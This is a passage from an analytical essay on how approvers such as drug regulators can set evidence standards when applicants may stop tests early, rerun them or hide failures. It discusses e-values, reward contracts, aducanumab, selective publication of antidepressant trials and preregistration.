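This agreement with current practice depends on which costs are included. A 5% test is about right for a cancer drug with fixed costs of $648 million and revenue of $13 billion. But those costs include research and development, much of which a company has already paid for when it decides on a final trial. If the company has an abandoned drug and needs only a $50 million trial, the deterrent level for the same revenue is 0.4%. For an average drug, Tetenov counts only the cost of the final trials, $119 million, but compares it with a profit of $802 million, which gives a level of about 15%. For the most profitable tenth of drugs, with sales 5.5 times the average, the level is 2.7%.

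A calculation in The Cancer Letter supports counting earlier costs. It starts with 400 ineffective drugs, of which 360 fail in mid-stage trials at a cost of $5 million each. The other 40 go through final trials costing $880 million in total, and one succeeds by luck. That drug would have to earn well over $2.5 billion to cover the cost of all the trials, about three times the cost of the final trials alone. This seems right for a company that sets out to develop worthless drugs from the beginning, but a company choosing among drugs that have already been through the earlier stages only has to pay for the final trials.

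### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) shows what can happen when a regulator departs from its usual standard. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled about 3,300 patients in total. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for *futility*, after an interim analysis of their pooled data indicated that neither was likely to succeed.

While Biogen was preparing that analysis, three more months of data came in, and once these were included the two trials had different results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, with a p-value of 0.012. In ENGAGE, they declined 2% more. Biogen concluded that EMERGE had shown a real benefit, and that ENGAGE had failed to show it because fewer of its patients had received the full dose for long enough. In October 2019, Biogen announced that it would apply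 for approval.

The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive, but its statistical reviewer thought the conflicting trials did not establish a benefit. In November 2020 an outside advisory committee voted on whether EMERGE on its own was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021. It relied on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and required Biogen to run another trial. The European Medicines Agency's committee recommended against approval that December, because it found no established link between clearing amyloid and patients getting better.

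Continuing after the futility analysis did not in itself make a false positive more likely. Stopping for poor results can only remove chances to succeed, and statisticians usually set the threshold for success as if the company might ignore the futility rule. Accepting one positive trial out of two was the larger problem, because it raises a worthless drug's chance of success from 0.0625% to 4.94%. Bates and colleagues cite aducanumab as a case where the FDA accepted evidence this weak.

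The two trials would have cost about $135 million at $41,000 per patient, the figure that Adusumilli and Vemulapati use. If one success out of two were always enough for approval, a company could expect to make money by running trials of that size on a placebo whenever approval would bring a profit above $2.7 billion. An earlier, smaller trial had looked promising, which gave Biogen reason to believe in its drug, so the concern is what later applicants might learn from the decision.

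They may have learned more from how insurers responded. Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year, but in April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Sales stayed very low, and in January 2024 Biogen announced it was abandoning the drug.

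## The view that evidence should hold whenever the applicant stops

Planned looks keep the false approval rate below its limit only if the company follows the plan. If a trial ends just short of the threshold, the company cannot add patients and test again without exceeding that limit, even if the drug looks promising. On the fifth view, the approver should ask for evidence that stays valid no matter when or why the applicant stops.

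### A bet against a bad product

Suppose a bettor thinks the product in the running example is good, and bets on its test results at odds that would be fair if it were bad. A bad product passes one test in five, so a winning bet on a pass returns five times the stake. The bettor starts with 1, never borrows, and places each bet before seeing the result. If the product is bad, no betting system makes money on average, so if the bettor gets rich, the approver has a reason to doubt that the product is bad.

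The bettor might stake three quarters of its wealth on a pass each time. A pass then multiplies its wealth by 1/4 + 5 × 3/4 = 4, and a fail multiplies it by 1/4. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios of a pass and a fail, and they average 1 when the product is bad.

Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen (2026) use the same game in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* to explain trials that record a success or a failure for each patient. If the bettor stakes a fraction *B* of its wealth, a success multiplies its wealth by 1 + *B*(1/*θ* − 1) and a failure by 1 − *B*, where *θ* is the success rate of a bad product. In the running example, if the product is good, wealth grows fastest in the long run with a stake of three quarters, called the *Kelly bet*, and typically grows by a factor of about 2.3 per test.

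An *e-value* is any measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is bad. The bettor's wealth after a fixed number of tests is one example. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if the product is bad, still averages at most 1 when the applicant stops, under any stopping rule.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville introduced in his 1939 thesis, limits the probability *P* that a bad product ever brings the bettor's wealth to a target *c*. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as its wealth reaches *c*. Its final wealth then averages at least *c* × *P*, but with a bad product it cannot average more than 1, so *P* is at most 1/*c*. The inequality also limits a Bayesian approver's false approvals.

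A bad product therefore has at most a 1/16 chance of ever reaching 16, and in the example the chance is exactly 1/16. To keep the false approval rate at or below 5%, the approver should wait until wealth reaches 20. Since each test changes wealth by a factor of four, the first level above 20 is 64, which takes a lead of three passes. A bad product has a 1/64 chance, or 1.6%, of ever reaching 64, and a good one takes five tests on average to get there. The expected number of tests rises slowly as the limit gets stricter, because it grows with the logarithm of the threshold, as Polson and colleagues show. Each further pass in the required lead cuts the false approval rate to a quarter of its previous value and adds an average of 1.7 tests for a good product.

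When there is only one kind of good product and one kind of bad, the wealth equals the number by which a Bayesian approver would multiply its prior odds. The Bayesian approver approves at 3.5 because of its prior and payoffs. An approver with a 5% limit waits until the wealth reaches 20, and it needs no prior but must still decide what counts as bad.

That decision matters for borderline products that pass half the time. At the odds above, such a product multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2.1 per test on average and eventually reaches any lead. The approver can guard against this by counting every product with a pass rate of 50% or less as bad. A winning bet then returns only twice the stake, so the best bet for a good product multiplies wealth by 1.6 after a pass and 0.4 after a fail. The guarantee now covers borderline products, but a good product needs more than 15 tests on average to reach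 20, instead of five.

### Contracts that the applicant can leave at any time

The contracts of Bates and colleagues deter companies with worthless drugs when each company runs a single trial of fixed size. Chugg and colleagues extend them to applicants that watch their results and stop when they like. The approver announces an entry cost *C*, a menu of reward schemes and, optionally, its own stopping rule, such as a deadline. The applicant pays *C* and picks a scheme. Before each test it can choose how to bet, and after each result it decides whether to continue.

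The approver wants a null applicant, whose product is bad, to receive at most *C* on average, whatever stopping rule it follows. Divided by *C*, the reward must then be an e-process, which is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 at every stopping time when the product is bad. When the applicant collects its whole reward at the end, a contract therefore deters null applicants if and only if every reward scheme on the menu is an e-process multiplied by *C*.

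Suppose the entry cost is $50 million and the reward is $50 million times the applicant's wealth when it stops. A null applicant that plans to stop when it is one pass ahead gets $200 million with probability 1/4, and otherwise keeps testing until its wealth has shrunk to nothing. If it waits for a lead of two, it gets $800 million with probability 1/16. Its average reward is $50 million under either plan, which equals the entry cost. An applicant with a good product is certain to reach either lead.

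How long that applicant keeps testing depends on its patience. Chugg and colleagues assume that it cares about the logarithm of its reward and discounts later payment. In the running example, with the reward measured as a multiple of the entry cost, the applicant does best to stop when it is six passes ahead if it loses a tenth of the value with each test, or as soon as it is one pass ahead if it loses half.

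Ordinary approval is an all-or-nothing version of this contract. If approval is worth *b* and the approver grants it when wealth reaches 1/*α*, a null applicant's expected revenue is at most *αb*, so it cannot expect to profit as long as *αb* is at most *C*. This is Tetenov's condition again, but it now covers every stopping rule. The same approach removes the expected profit from the cheap retries that could earn a company $931 million from a worthless drug. If the approver multiplies the evidence from all the attempts and waits for the product to reach 20, that company succeeds at most 5% of the time, however often it tries. Approval is worth $1 billion to the company, so its expected revenue is at most $50 million, which is the cost of the first trial.

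The approver still has to know what entry costs the applicant. Chugg and colleagues interpret *C* as the up-front cost of the research, including staff, infrastructure and permissions. If a contract is designed for a cost of $50 million, a company that already has most of these from another project might spend only $20 million, and would make $30 million on average from a worthless drug.

Their contract gives no credit for money spent after entry. Bates and colleagues had proposed a version that does, but only for a number of rounds fixed in advance. Without that limit, an applicant's losses could grow indefinitely, and the usual proof that the applicant cannot expect to profit would fail. A gambler with unlimited credit has the same advantage, because doubling the stake after every loss is certain to put the gambler ahead eventually.

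### Paying in stages

A company may not want to wait until the end for its reward. A regulator could let it sell a drug to a small group of patients on early evidence and to a larger group later. The company keeps what it has already earned, so its total rewards can only rise, whereas the bettor's wealth can also fall.

The approver cannot pay for the highest wealth reached so far, because a null applicant's average reward would then have no upper limit. A bad product has chances of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64 of reaching a wealth of 4, 16 and 64, and the extra payments at those levels would be 3*C*, 12*C* and 48*C*. Each level would therefore add three quarters of *C* to the average reward, and the levels continue indefinitely.

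Chugg and colleagues instead have the approver promise a fixed payment the first time the evidence reaches each of several milestones. By Ville's inequality, a payment *r* at evidence level *a* costs at most *r*/*a* on average if the product is bad. The approver can divide its payments among the milestones as it likes, provided these average costs add up to no more than *C*. Here is one schedule for an entry cost of $50 million:

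| Evidence reached | Lead needed | Chance for a bad product | Payment | Average cost if the product is bad | Average tests for a good product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 pass | 1/4 | $60 million | $15 million | 1.7 |
| 16 | 2 passes | 1/16 | $240 million | $15 million | 3.3 |
| 64 | 3 passes | 1/64 | $1,280 million | $20 million | 5 |

A null applicant receives $50 million on average from this schedule, even if it continues forever. An applicant with a good product collects all three payments, a total of $1.58 billion. The approver could instead use the whole budget for a single payment, either $3.2 billion at the last milestone or $200 million at the first. Early payments help companies that are short of cash, but they reduce the total a good product can earn.

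The approver can also raise the payment smoothly as the highest evidence so far, *a*, increases. One such scheme pays *C* × (√*a* − 1), where *C* is the entry cost. It returns the entry cost at an evidence level of 4, three times the entry cost at 16 and seven times at 64. Some other schemes return half the entry cost or more after the first test, whatever the result. This is an expensive use of the budget because every null applicant receives the money.

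The schedule also affects how applicants bet. Chugg and colleagues simulated a product that succeeds 70% of the time against a standard of 50%, with milestones at 2, 4 and 8. A patient applicant that always placed the Kelly bet earned at least 98% of the best possible reward. The same strategy earned only 63% for an applicant that lost a tenth of the value with each test and had most of the budget on the last milestone. That applicant would have done better to stake about 68% of its wealth each time instead of the Kelly bet of 40%.

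### Sharing the cost of testing

These contracts keep null applicants from profiting, but they don't help an applicant that has a good product but cannot afford to continue testing. In the running example, an applicant that pays 1/24 per test and needs a lead of three gives up after one failed test. McClellan's approver would lower the threshold at that point. It could instead keep the threshold and pay part of the testing costs.

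Suppose the approver refunds a quarter of all testing costs, but only to applicants that win approval. An applicant one fail behind now finds it just worthwhile to continue. The approver accepts 28.2 good products and 1.0 bad ones per 100, compared with 22.6 and 0.8 without the refund. Its gain, net of refunds, rises from 41.1 to about 49, almost the same as with a threshold that falls from three to two. An applicant that knows its product is bad still stays away, because its first test costs 0.042 and its chance of approval is at most 0.016.

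In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) work out the best refund of this kind. In their model, neither side knows how well the product works. The developer runs trials one after another, chooses the size of each, and can quit at any point. The regulator multiplies the e-values from the trials, approves the product once the result reaches a threshold, and then repays a fixed share of the developer's total costs.

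They apply the model to antibiotics, which many large drug companies have stopped developing because sales are low. In the simulation, an antibiotic that works for 65% of patients has to beat a benchmark of 50%, with a false approval rate of at most 5%. The developer can run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each. A trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and approval brings in $240 million. Four full trials would cost $248 million, so a developer that needed all of them would lose money even if it won approval.

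If approval is worth $2 billion to society, the best refund is 10.8% of costs. It reduces the developer's chance of quitting by about 22% and raises the benefit to society by about 5.5%. Letting the developer test in stages helps much more. It raises the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with a single trial of up to 800 patients, even when the single trial also has the best possible refund.

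The result depends on a formula for the evidence that suits this antibiotic. With a benchmark of 50%, each success multiplies the evidence by about 1.46 and each failure by about 0.54, so the evidence tends to grow only if the success rate is above 62%. At 65%, it reaches 20 after roughly 100 patients. At 60%, the antibiotic would still be better than the benchmark, but the evidence would tend to shrink, and most developers would give up or run out of trials. Artola Velasco and colleagues show how to use other e-values, and a regulator that expected modest improvements would need smaller bets.

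### What the guarantee costs

An approver that is sure the applicant will keep to its plan can approve more good products without an e-process. Suppose the applicant in the running example can run at most seven tests. If the approver requires a lead of three at any point, it approves 88% of good products. If it instead requires at least four passes out of seven, it approves 97%, and the false approval rate is 3.3%, below the 5% limit.

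However, the second rule leaves little room for a change of plan. If applicants with three passes out of seven run one more test, and the approver counts a pass on it as their fourth, the false approval rate rises to 5.6%. Under the first rule, applicants could keep testing indefinitely and the rate would stay at or below 1.6%.

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) measure the disadvantage in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, using a simulated trial that compares two treatments, with 20 equally spaced looks at the data and a false positive rate of at most 2.5%. The *group-sequential* rule in the table is a planned boundary of the O'Brien-Fleming type.

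| Rule | Effective treatments detected | Average patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential boundary | 86.1% | about 140 |
| E-process | 72.3% | about 140 |
| Bayesian rule, posterior of about 99.8% | 68.8% | about 134 |

The e-process misses 28 in every 100 effective treatments, twice as many as the group-sequential boundary, in trials of about the same average length. That is a large loss of power in exchange for flexibility that a company may never use. When investigators look at the results continuously, the e-process misses fewer effective treatments than the group-sequential boundary. Sokolova and Sokolov therefore recommend group-sequential rules for trials with fixed looks, and e-processes for trials whose schedule is likely to change. Their example of the second kind is REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial that began enrolling COVID-19 patients within two days of the World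 Health Organization's pandemic declaration and eventually covered 66 treatments.

Better betting can narrow the gap. The Kelly bet is best for a trial that might continue forever, but most trials have a maximum size. For small trials without a comparison group, which are common in early cancer research, Baas and colleagues work backwards from that maximum to find the best bet at each point. E-values built from these bets perform about as well as standard designs. They also cite Taga and colleagues, who found that a bettor with a deadline should stake more than the Kelly bet when behind and less when ahead.

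In the running example, a bettor that has 16 and wants to reach 20 needs to stake only 1. A pass takes it to 20, and a fail leaves it with 15 instead of the 4 it would have after a Kelly bet. If it always stakes just enough to reach 20, the false approval rate rises from 1.6% to about 4.9%, just under the permitted 5%, and more good products gain approval early.

But some of the resulting approvals would look odd to a Bayesian. A product could pass its first two tests, fail the next six, pass once more and win approval, even though Bayes' rule gives it less than a 1% chance of being good. The false approval rate is still below 5%, because few bad products pass their first two tests. Polson and colleagues argue more generally that a measure of evidence can satisfy Ville's inequality without leading to good decisions, and that likelihood ratios do both. An approver that lets applicants choose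 their own bets should therefore also check the posterior.

### Adaptive designs and e-values

Drug companies can already change a trial partway through by using *confirmatory adaptive designs*. After the first stage, the company calculates the trial's *conditional error*, the chance that a worthless drug would still succeed given the results so far. It can then redesign the second stage, for example by adding patients, as long as a worthless drug's chance of success under the new design is no higher than the conditional error.

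Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that adaptive designs are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values. If *A* is the conditional error and *α* the permitted false approval rate, *A*/*α* is an e-value for the first stage. The e-value for the second stage is 1/*A* if the drug succeeds and 0 if it fails. The product of the two is 1/*α* for a success, which is exactly the threshold for approval, and 0 for a failure.

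An adaptive design normally uses up the whole permitted error rate, so an applicant that fails has no wealth left to bet with. An applicant that passes three of the seven tests above is in this position, and an eighth test cannot help it. With the Kelly bet, the same applicant would have a wealth of 1/4 and could continue, though it would then need four more passes than fails to reach 64. Brannath and Fischer conclude that a test cannot both use up the error rate and leave room for more testing, so the approver has to choose between detecting more good products within the plan and letting applicants go beyond it.

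E-values also let the approver choose the error rate after seeing the data, as *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) explains. Brannath and Fischer give the example of two treatments for the same disease, one of which turns out to have more side effects. The approver might reasonably want stronger evidence that that treatment works, but with an ordinary p-value it would have had to set the stricter level in advance. If it uses e-values and decides afterwards, the guarantee still holds in an averaged form that gives more weight to false approvals at stricter levels.

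### Online experiments

Methods that allow continuous monitoring have spread furthest among technology companies. Chugg and colleagues list Spotify, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that run sequential experiments, along with Eppo and GrowthBook, which provide software for such experiments. A team that tests a new version of a web page can watch the results arrive all day and wants to withdraw a harmful version quickly. Sokolova and Sokolov found that e-processes detect more than group-sequential rules under continuous monitoring, which is close to how such a team works.

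Chugg and colleagues also describe a company's internal experimentation platform as a principal-agent problem, because the team that built a feature wants to launch it, while the company wants to launch only features that work. The companies' use of sequential tests shows that the statistics are practical at scale, but it provides no evidence on whether reward contracts deter weak applicants, because a team testing its own feature pays no entry cost and receives no milestone payments.

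Drug regulators have much less experience with e-values. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest that companies translate them into p-values by dividing 1 by the highest wealth reached, so that a wealth of 64 becomes a p-value of 0.016. They believe e-values could fit within the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials, but note that software for running such trials is less mature than software for group-sequential designs.

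### Choosing the best attempt afterwards

Ville's inequality allows the applicant to stop whenever it likes, but not to choose its bets after seeing the results. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) uses "e-hacking" to mean trying many betting strategies on the same data and reporting only the most profitable. For example, an applicant that stakes everything on each of two tests reaches 25 only if it passes both, which happens 4% of the time with a bad product. If it runs three tests and decides afterwards which two it bet on, it can claim 25 after any two passes, and a bad product gets at least two passes 10.4% of the time.

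Running several attempts and showing only the best has a larger effect. Suppose an applicant makes ten independent attempts, each starting again from 1 and continuing for as long as it likes. A bad product reaches 16 in any one of them with probability 1/16, so it reaches 16 in at least one with probability

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ = 48%

At the stricter level of 64, the probability is 15% instead of 1.6%, because the largest of the ten attempts is not a valid e-process even though each attempt is.

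An approver that sees all ten attempts can restore the guarantee by multiplying their final values, which treats the attempts as one long series of bets. If one attempt ended at 64 and the other nine at 1/4, the product is 1/4,096. This works only if each attempt uses fresh data, because otherwise the applicant could count a single lucky pass ten times.

Averaging works even when the attempts share data. In the same case, the average is 6.6, well below the 20 that the approver needs. Vovk and Wang (2020) report in *True and false discoveries with independent e-values* that essentially no other way of combining the attempts does better than averaging when they may depend on each other in any way. They also find that other methods can do much better when the attempts are independent.

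The applicant must decide in advance how many attempts to average, or the guarantee can fail. Suppose it stops each attempt once it is one pass ahead, and makes a second attempt only if the first never gets ahead. A bad product gets ahead in the first attempt with probability 1/4, which gives a value of 4. Otherwise the first attempt is worth 0, and the average of the two attempts has an expected value of 1/2. The expected value of the reported evidence is then 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 1.375, which is more than the 1 that the guarantee allows.

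To avoid this, the approver can fix the weights in advance, giving the first attempt a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The weights never add up to more than 1, so the applicant can make as many attempts as it wants. But the approver must know which attempt came first, because an applicant that hid nine failures could present its tenth attempt as its first and get a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/1,024.

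## Whether failed tests can be hidden

Hidden failures can defeat more than the e-process, because most of the rules so far assume that the approver sees every result.

Suppose each applicant in the running example can run five tests in private and needs to show only one pass. A good product almost always passes at least one of the five, and a bad one does so with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. An approver that assumes each applicant ran only one test approves 77 of the 100 products, 30 good and 47 bad. It believes 63% of them are good, but only 39% are, and it loses about 81 instead of gaining 6.

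If the approver knows that every applicant can run five free tests, it can protect itself by requiring three passes. At worst, the applicant failed the other two, which still leaves a likelihood ratio of 4. The approver accepts 28.3 good products and 4.1 bad ones and gains 44, as much as if it had seen all five results.

The decision is harder when the approver doesn't know how many tests an applicant could have run. If half the applicants can run one test and half can run five, only 47% of the products with a passed test are good, so the approver should not approve a product on a single pass. This is unfair to an applicant that ran one test and passed it, but that applicant cannot prove it ran no others. Applicants may therefore want a public register of tests as much as the approver does.

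*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an applicant that publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in private. Only the applicant knows how many more it can run. If the approver is uncertain enough about that number, and the applicant could gain by choosing which results to disclose after its ideal public experiment, the applicant always does worse than if it could promise to run no other experiments.

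### How many passes persuade

Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, ask what an approver should believe when it sees only the results an applicant chose to show. The applicant decides after each test whether to pay for another, and it can hide results but cannot forge them. The approver does not see how many tests were run or how long they took.

Suppose again that approval is worth 1 to the applicant and each test costs 1/24. If one pass is enough for approval, even an applicant that is sure its product is bad will keep testing, because each test has a 20% chance of a pass, which is worth far more than the test costs. Every product eventually passes, so the approver learns nothing about a product from its pass.

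More generally, let *q* be the chance that a bad product passes a test, *c* the cost of a test and *U* the value of approval. A bad product needs 1/*q* tests on average for each pass, so *n* passes cost it *nc*/*q*. If this is no more than *U*, the applicant never gives up. For *n* passes to mean anything, therefore,

*n* > *qU*/*c*

In the running example, *qU*/*c* is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8, so the approver must require at least five passes. Some applicants then give up after early fails. Those with bad products do so more often, so the approver learns something when an applicant doesn't give up.

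Felgenhauer and Schulte assume that good and bad products are equally common, but the table keeps the 30% prior and ignores delay. It shows what would happen to 100 products if the approver accepted a given number of passes and applicants responded as well as they could.

| Passes required | An applicant with no passes gives up after | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Share of approvals that are good | Approver's gain |
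|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | never | 30 | 70 | 30% | −150 |
| 5 | 3 fails | 29.8 | 34.2 | 47% | −43 |
| 6 | 2 fails | 28.7 | 13.7 | 68% | 16 |
| 7 | 1 fail | 23.8 | 4.1 | 85% | 35 |
| 8 | 1 fail | 23.0 | 1.7 | 93% | 41 |

If the applicant had hidden no failed tests, five passes would mean a 99.8% chance that the product is good. The actual chance is 47%, and the approver needs six passes to get it above 60%. Felgenhauer and Schulte find that several approval standards can be stable at once. Applicants prefer the lowest stable standard, but a higher one always means that a larger share of approved products are good.

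If applicants can hide failed tests and testing is free, no number of passes will persuade the approver, because every applicant would keep testing until it had enough. Henry and Ottaviani treated testing costs as a problem because these costs make applicants quit too early. But when failures are hidden, passes are informative only because testing is costly. An AI developer that could privately rerun an automated assessment for almost nothing would be close to having free tests.

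The standard also depends on who is applying. If approval were worth ten times as much to the applicant, the approver would have to require more than 48 passes. Felgenhauer and Schulte use this to explain why a small group of environmentalists can be more persuasive than a big firm with the same evidence. An approver that can only read a limited number of results may be unable to trust a rich applicant at all. It could then restrict which methods count, to make favourable results more expensive to find.

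Their result also requires fairly accurate tests. If a good product passes only slightly more often than a bad one, any standard may either let every applicant through or stop them all from starting.

### When hidden testing produces more research

Hidden testing can also lead applicants to do more research. In *Disclosure of research results* (Henry 2009), the applicant chooses at the start how much research to do, and the approver does not see this choice. If the approver expected three tests, the applicant could secretly run a fourth and leave out the worst result. The approver therefore expects the applicant to run so many tests that adding another would not be worth the cost, and treats any missing result as a failure. The applicant has to run all the expected tests and, in the main case, discloses every result.

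The applicant is worse off than if the approver could observe its research, but the extra research can benefit society. Compulsory disclosure removes the reason for the extra research, so it can do harm. Henry also finds cases in which the applicant does withhold evidence, which makes compulsory disclosure more attractive.

When an applicant can decide after each result whether to continue, as in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the approver is usually unsure how many tests the applicant has run. The approver may still prefer hidden testing. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the applicant design each experiment as it goes. They find that private experiments persuade less often than public ones but give the approver better information, and that decisions improve as the applicant's stakes rise.

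The running example gives a similar result. Suppose the approver can only say yes or no to the evidence in front of it. When tests are public, applicants stop once they are one pass ahead. The approver then accepts 45 products, of which 63% are good, and gains 7. When applicants can hide failed tests and the standard is six passes, the approver accepts 42 products, of which 68% are good, and gains 16. Applicants pay for 6.8 tests on average instead of 1.9.

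This advantage mostly disappears if the approver can commit to a threshold. The approver gains 44 by requiring a lead of two in public tests, and 43 by requiring nine passes in hidden tests, which takes much more testing. In this example, secrecy mainly helps an approver that cannot commit, and it helps less than commitment would.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) describes another way disclosure can do harm. A company tests a product that is already on the market, and the regulator decides whether to withdraw it. The company would want to withdraw a product it found to be unsafe, perhaps because of lawsuits, but it tolerates more risk than the regulator does. Testing may give a conclusive answer, and the longer it goes on without one, the less safe the product looks.

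If the regulator sees all the tests, the company may stop testing as soon as further inconclusive results would lead the regulator to withdraw the product. If testing is hidden, the company can continue without that risk, and it reports its results only if they prove that the product is unsafe. When the regulator is initially inclined to keep the product and the two sides' standards are far apart, both do better with hidden testing. When the standards are close, the regulator does better with a registry. This defence of hidden testing does not apply to an applicant like the one in the running example, which gains as much from a bad product as from a good one and so would also hide proof of danger.

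### The antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known comparison of a complete record with a selected one. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 studies, which included 12,564 patients and tested 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. They then searched for a journal article on each study.

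Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application. They specify their methods in advance and later submit the raw data for the FDA's statisticians to reanalyse, safeguards that journal readers did not have.

| FDA's judgement of the study | Studies | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
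| Questionable or negative | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the studies positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive. Unpublished studies account for only part of this difference. Journals presented 11 studies as positive that the FDA had not judged positive. In all 11, the main result, which the company had named in advance, was not significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

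Selective reporting also made the drugs look more effective to doctors than they were. The average effect in the journals was 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data, and the published effect was larger for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. But each drug still did better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all of its trials.

In *Prying Open the File Drawer*, a commentary on the study, Sparks (2009) recalls a more extreme possibility that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described in 1979, in which journals publish the 5% of studies that are false positives while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers.

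Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. They may also have counted too many studies as unpublished, because they left out articles that covered several studies at once. Because they looked only at approved drugs and registered trials, their counts cannot show whether companies hid any trials from the FDA itself.

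### Two positive trials out of how many?

If the approver asks for two positive trials at the 2.5% level but doesn't limit how many trials the applicant can run, a worthless drug's chance of approval rises from 0.0625% with two trials to 0.6% with five, 2.5% with ten and 8.8% with twenty. With ten trials, requiring two successes gives no more protection than running a single trial at the 2.5% level.

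By Felgenhauer and Schulte's reasoning, a company would keep testing a worthless drug if the expected profit from approval exceeded the cost of the trials. Bates and colleagues assumed that two trials cost $50 million. At that rate, a worthless drug would need 80 trials, costing $2 billion, on average to succeed twice. That would be worthwhile for a company expecting a $10 billion profit but not for one expecting $1 billion. If the company expecting $10 billion could hide its failures, the approver would have to require more than ten positive trials to deter it.

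Hiding dozens of trials would be very difficult because hospitals, patients and ethics boards would know about them. The calculation is more worrying for tests that a company can run cheaply and without outsiders.

The approver also has to take account of the failures it sees, because counting only successes gives up much of the benefit of a complete file. A worthless drug with six trials has a 0.9% chance of at least two successes, 14 times its chance of succeeding in both of two trials. In the running example, a product with two passes and four fails has a 2.6% chance of being good. The antidepressants had about six studies each, of which about three were positive. Luck does not explain those results, since only about two of the 74 studies would have been positive by chance if the drugs were worthless.

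A strict cap on attempts would be too harsh because, as Turner and colleagues stress, even trials of effective drugs often fail. The approver can allow more trials if it weighs all of them together.

### What registration misses

Registration matters most under the view that the stopping rule is irrelevant, because the posterior is accurate only if the approver has all the results or knows how the applicant selected them. An e-process also requires a complete list of attempts. The approver in Henry and Ottaviani's model doesn't need a complete list if it knows how long the research lasted. Registration matters least under Tetenov's rule, because a company with a worthless drug loses money on average by testing it again, secretly or not, unless repeat tests are cheap.

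Registration can also encourage fraud. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer 2021) models a researcher who can fake a result at some loss to themselves and prefers publishing true claims to false ones. In one example, tests are 80% accurate, and the journal gains 1 from each true claim and loses 1 from each false one. Without registration, the researcher tests up to four times before giving up, and the journal's average gain is 0.204. Registration limits the researcher to one test. The journal's gain would rise to 0.3 if the researcher stayed honest, but this researcher fakes a success after a failure, and the gain falls to zero.

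Felgenhauer thinks the same problem could arise in drug approval. It is probably smaller where the approver checks the raw data, as the FDA does. An approver could also register every attempt but allow more than one, so that applicants would have less reason to cheat after a failure.

A company can try to get around registration by running unregistered pilot tests, but these are not always harmful. Suppose each applicant in the running example runs up to five secret pilots, and registers a fresh test only if it passes one of them. The approver ignores the pilots and accepts products that pass the registered test. It approves 24 good products and 9 bad ones. Its gain is about 20, compared with 6 if every applicant went straight to the registered test. The pilots cannot make a bad product more likely to pass the fresh test, and some applicants with bad products fail every pilot and never register.

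Pilots are more dangerous if the company learns from them how to pass without a better product, for example by choosing the measure on which its drug happened to look good. In the worst case, a company registers a test after seeing the result and claims to have planned it all along. The approver is then no better protected than in the original example, where it lost 81.

To find out how much applicants hide, researchers need a list of tests that the applicants did not compile. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's list with the journals, and other researchers have used the records of ethics boards and funders. Comparing the drug trials that ethics boards approve with the files that companies later submit to the FDA would show how many trials the FDA never sees. Tests without patients may leave no outside record, so an approver would need the power to inspect the company's own records.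 Without an independent list, researchers can look for signs of selection in the reported results, such as an excess of results just past the threshold, but Turner and colleagues warn that no known statistical test can reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

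## What results clustered just past a threshold show

*Bunching* is an excess of reported results just on the passing side of a threshold. Applicants can produce it without hiding anything, but researchers who find it often suspect *p-hacking*, which *Big little lies* defines broadly as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one.

In the running example, every accepted product appears to have a likelihood ratio of exactly 4, just above the threshold of 3.5. This happens both when applicants disclose all their tests and stop once they are one pass ahead, and when they hide up to four failures and show a single pass. Someone who saw only the final strength of the evidence would find the same cluster in both cases, even though 63% of accepted products are good with full disclosure and 39% are good without it.

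Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts that results will cluster just past the threshold whenever evidence arrives in small amounts and the applicant decides when to apply, because the applicant stops as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold. McClellan's falling thresholds would produce several clusters, such as one at a lead of three and another at a lead of two.

### Four causes

| Cause | What the applicant does | Usual pattern in the results | Record that would reveal it |
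|---|---|---|---|
| Open optional stopping | Adds data until the total passes, and discloses everything | A spike just past the threshold | Dated results from every look |
| Hidden reruns | Repeats a failed test and reports only the pass | A step at the threshold | A log of every test |
| Selective continuation | Drops products with poor early results | No break, but more passes in later phases | Early and late results for the same product |
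| Selective reporting | Leaves out whole studies that failed | A step at the threshold | An independent list of studies |

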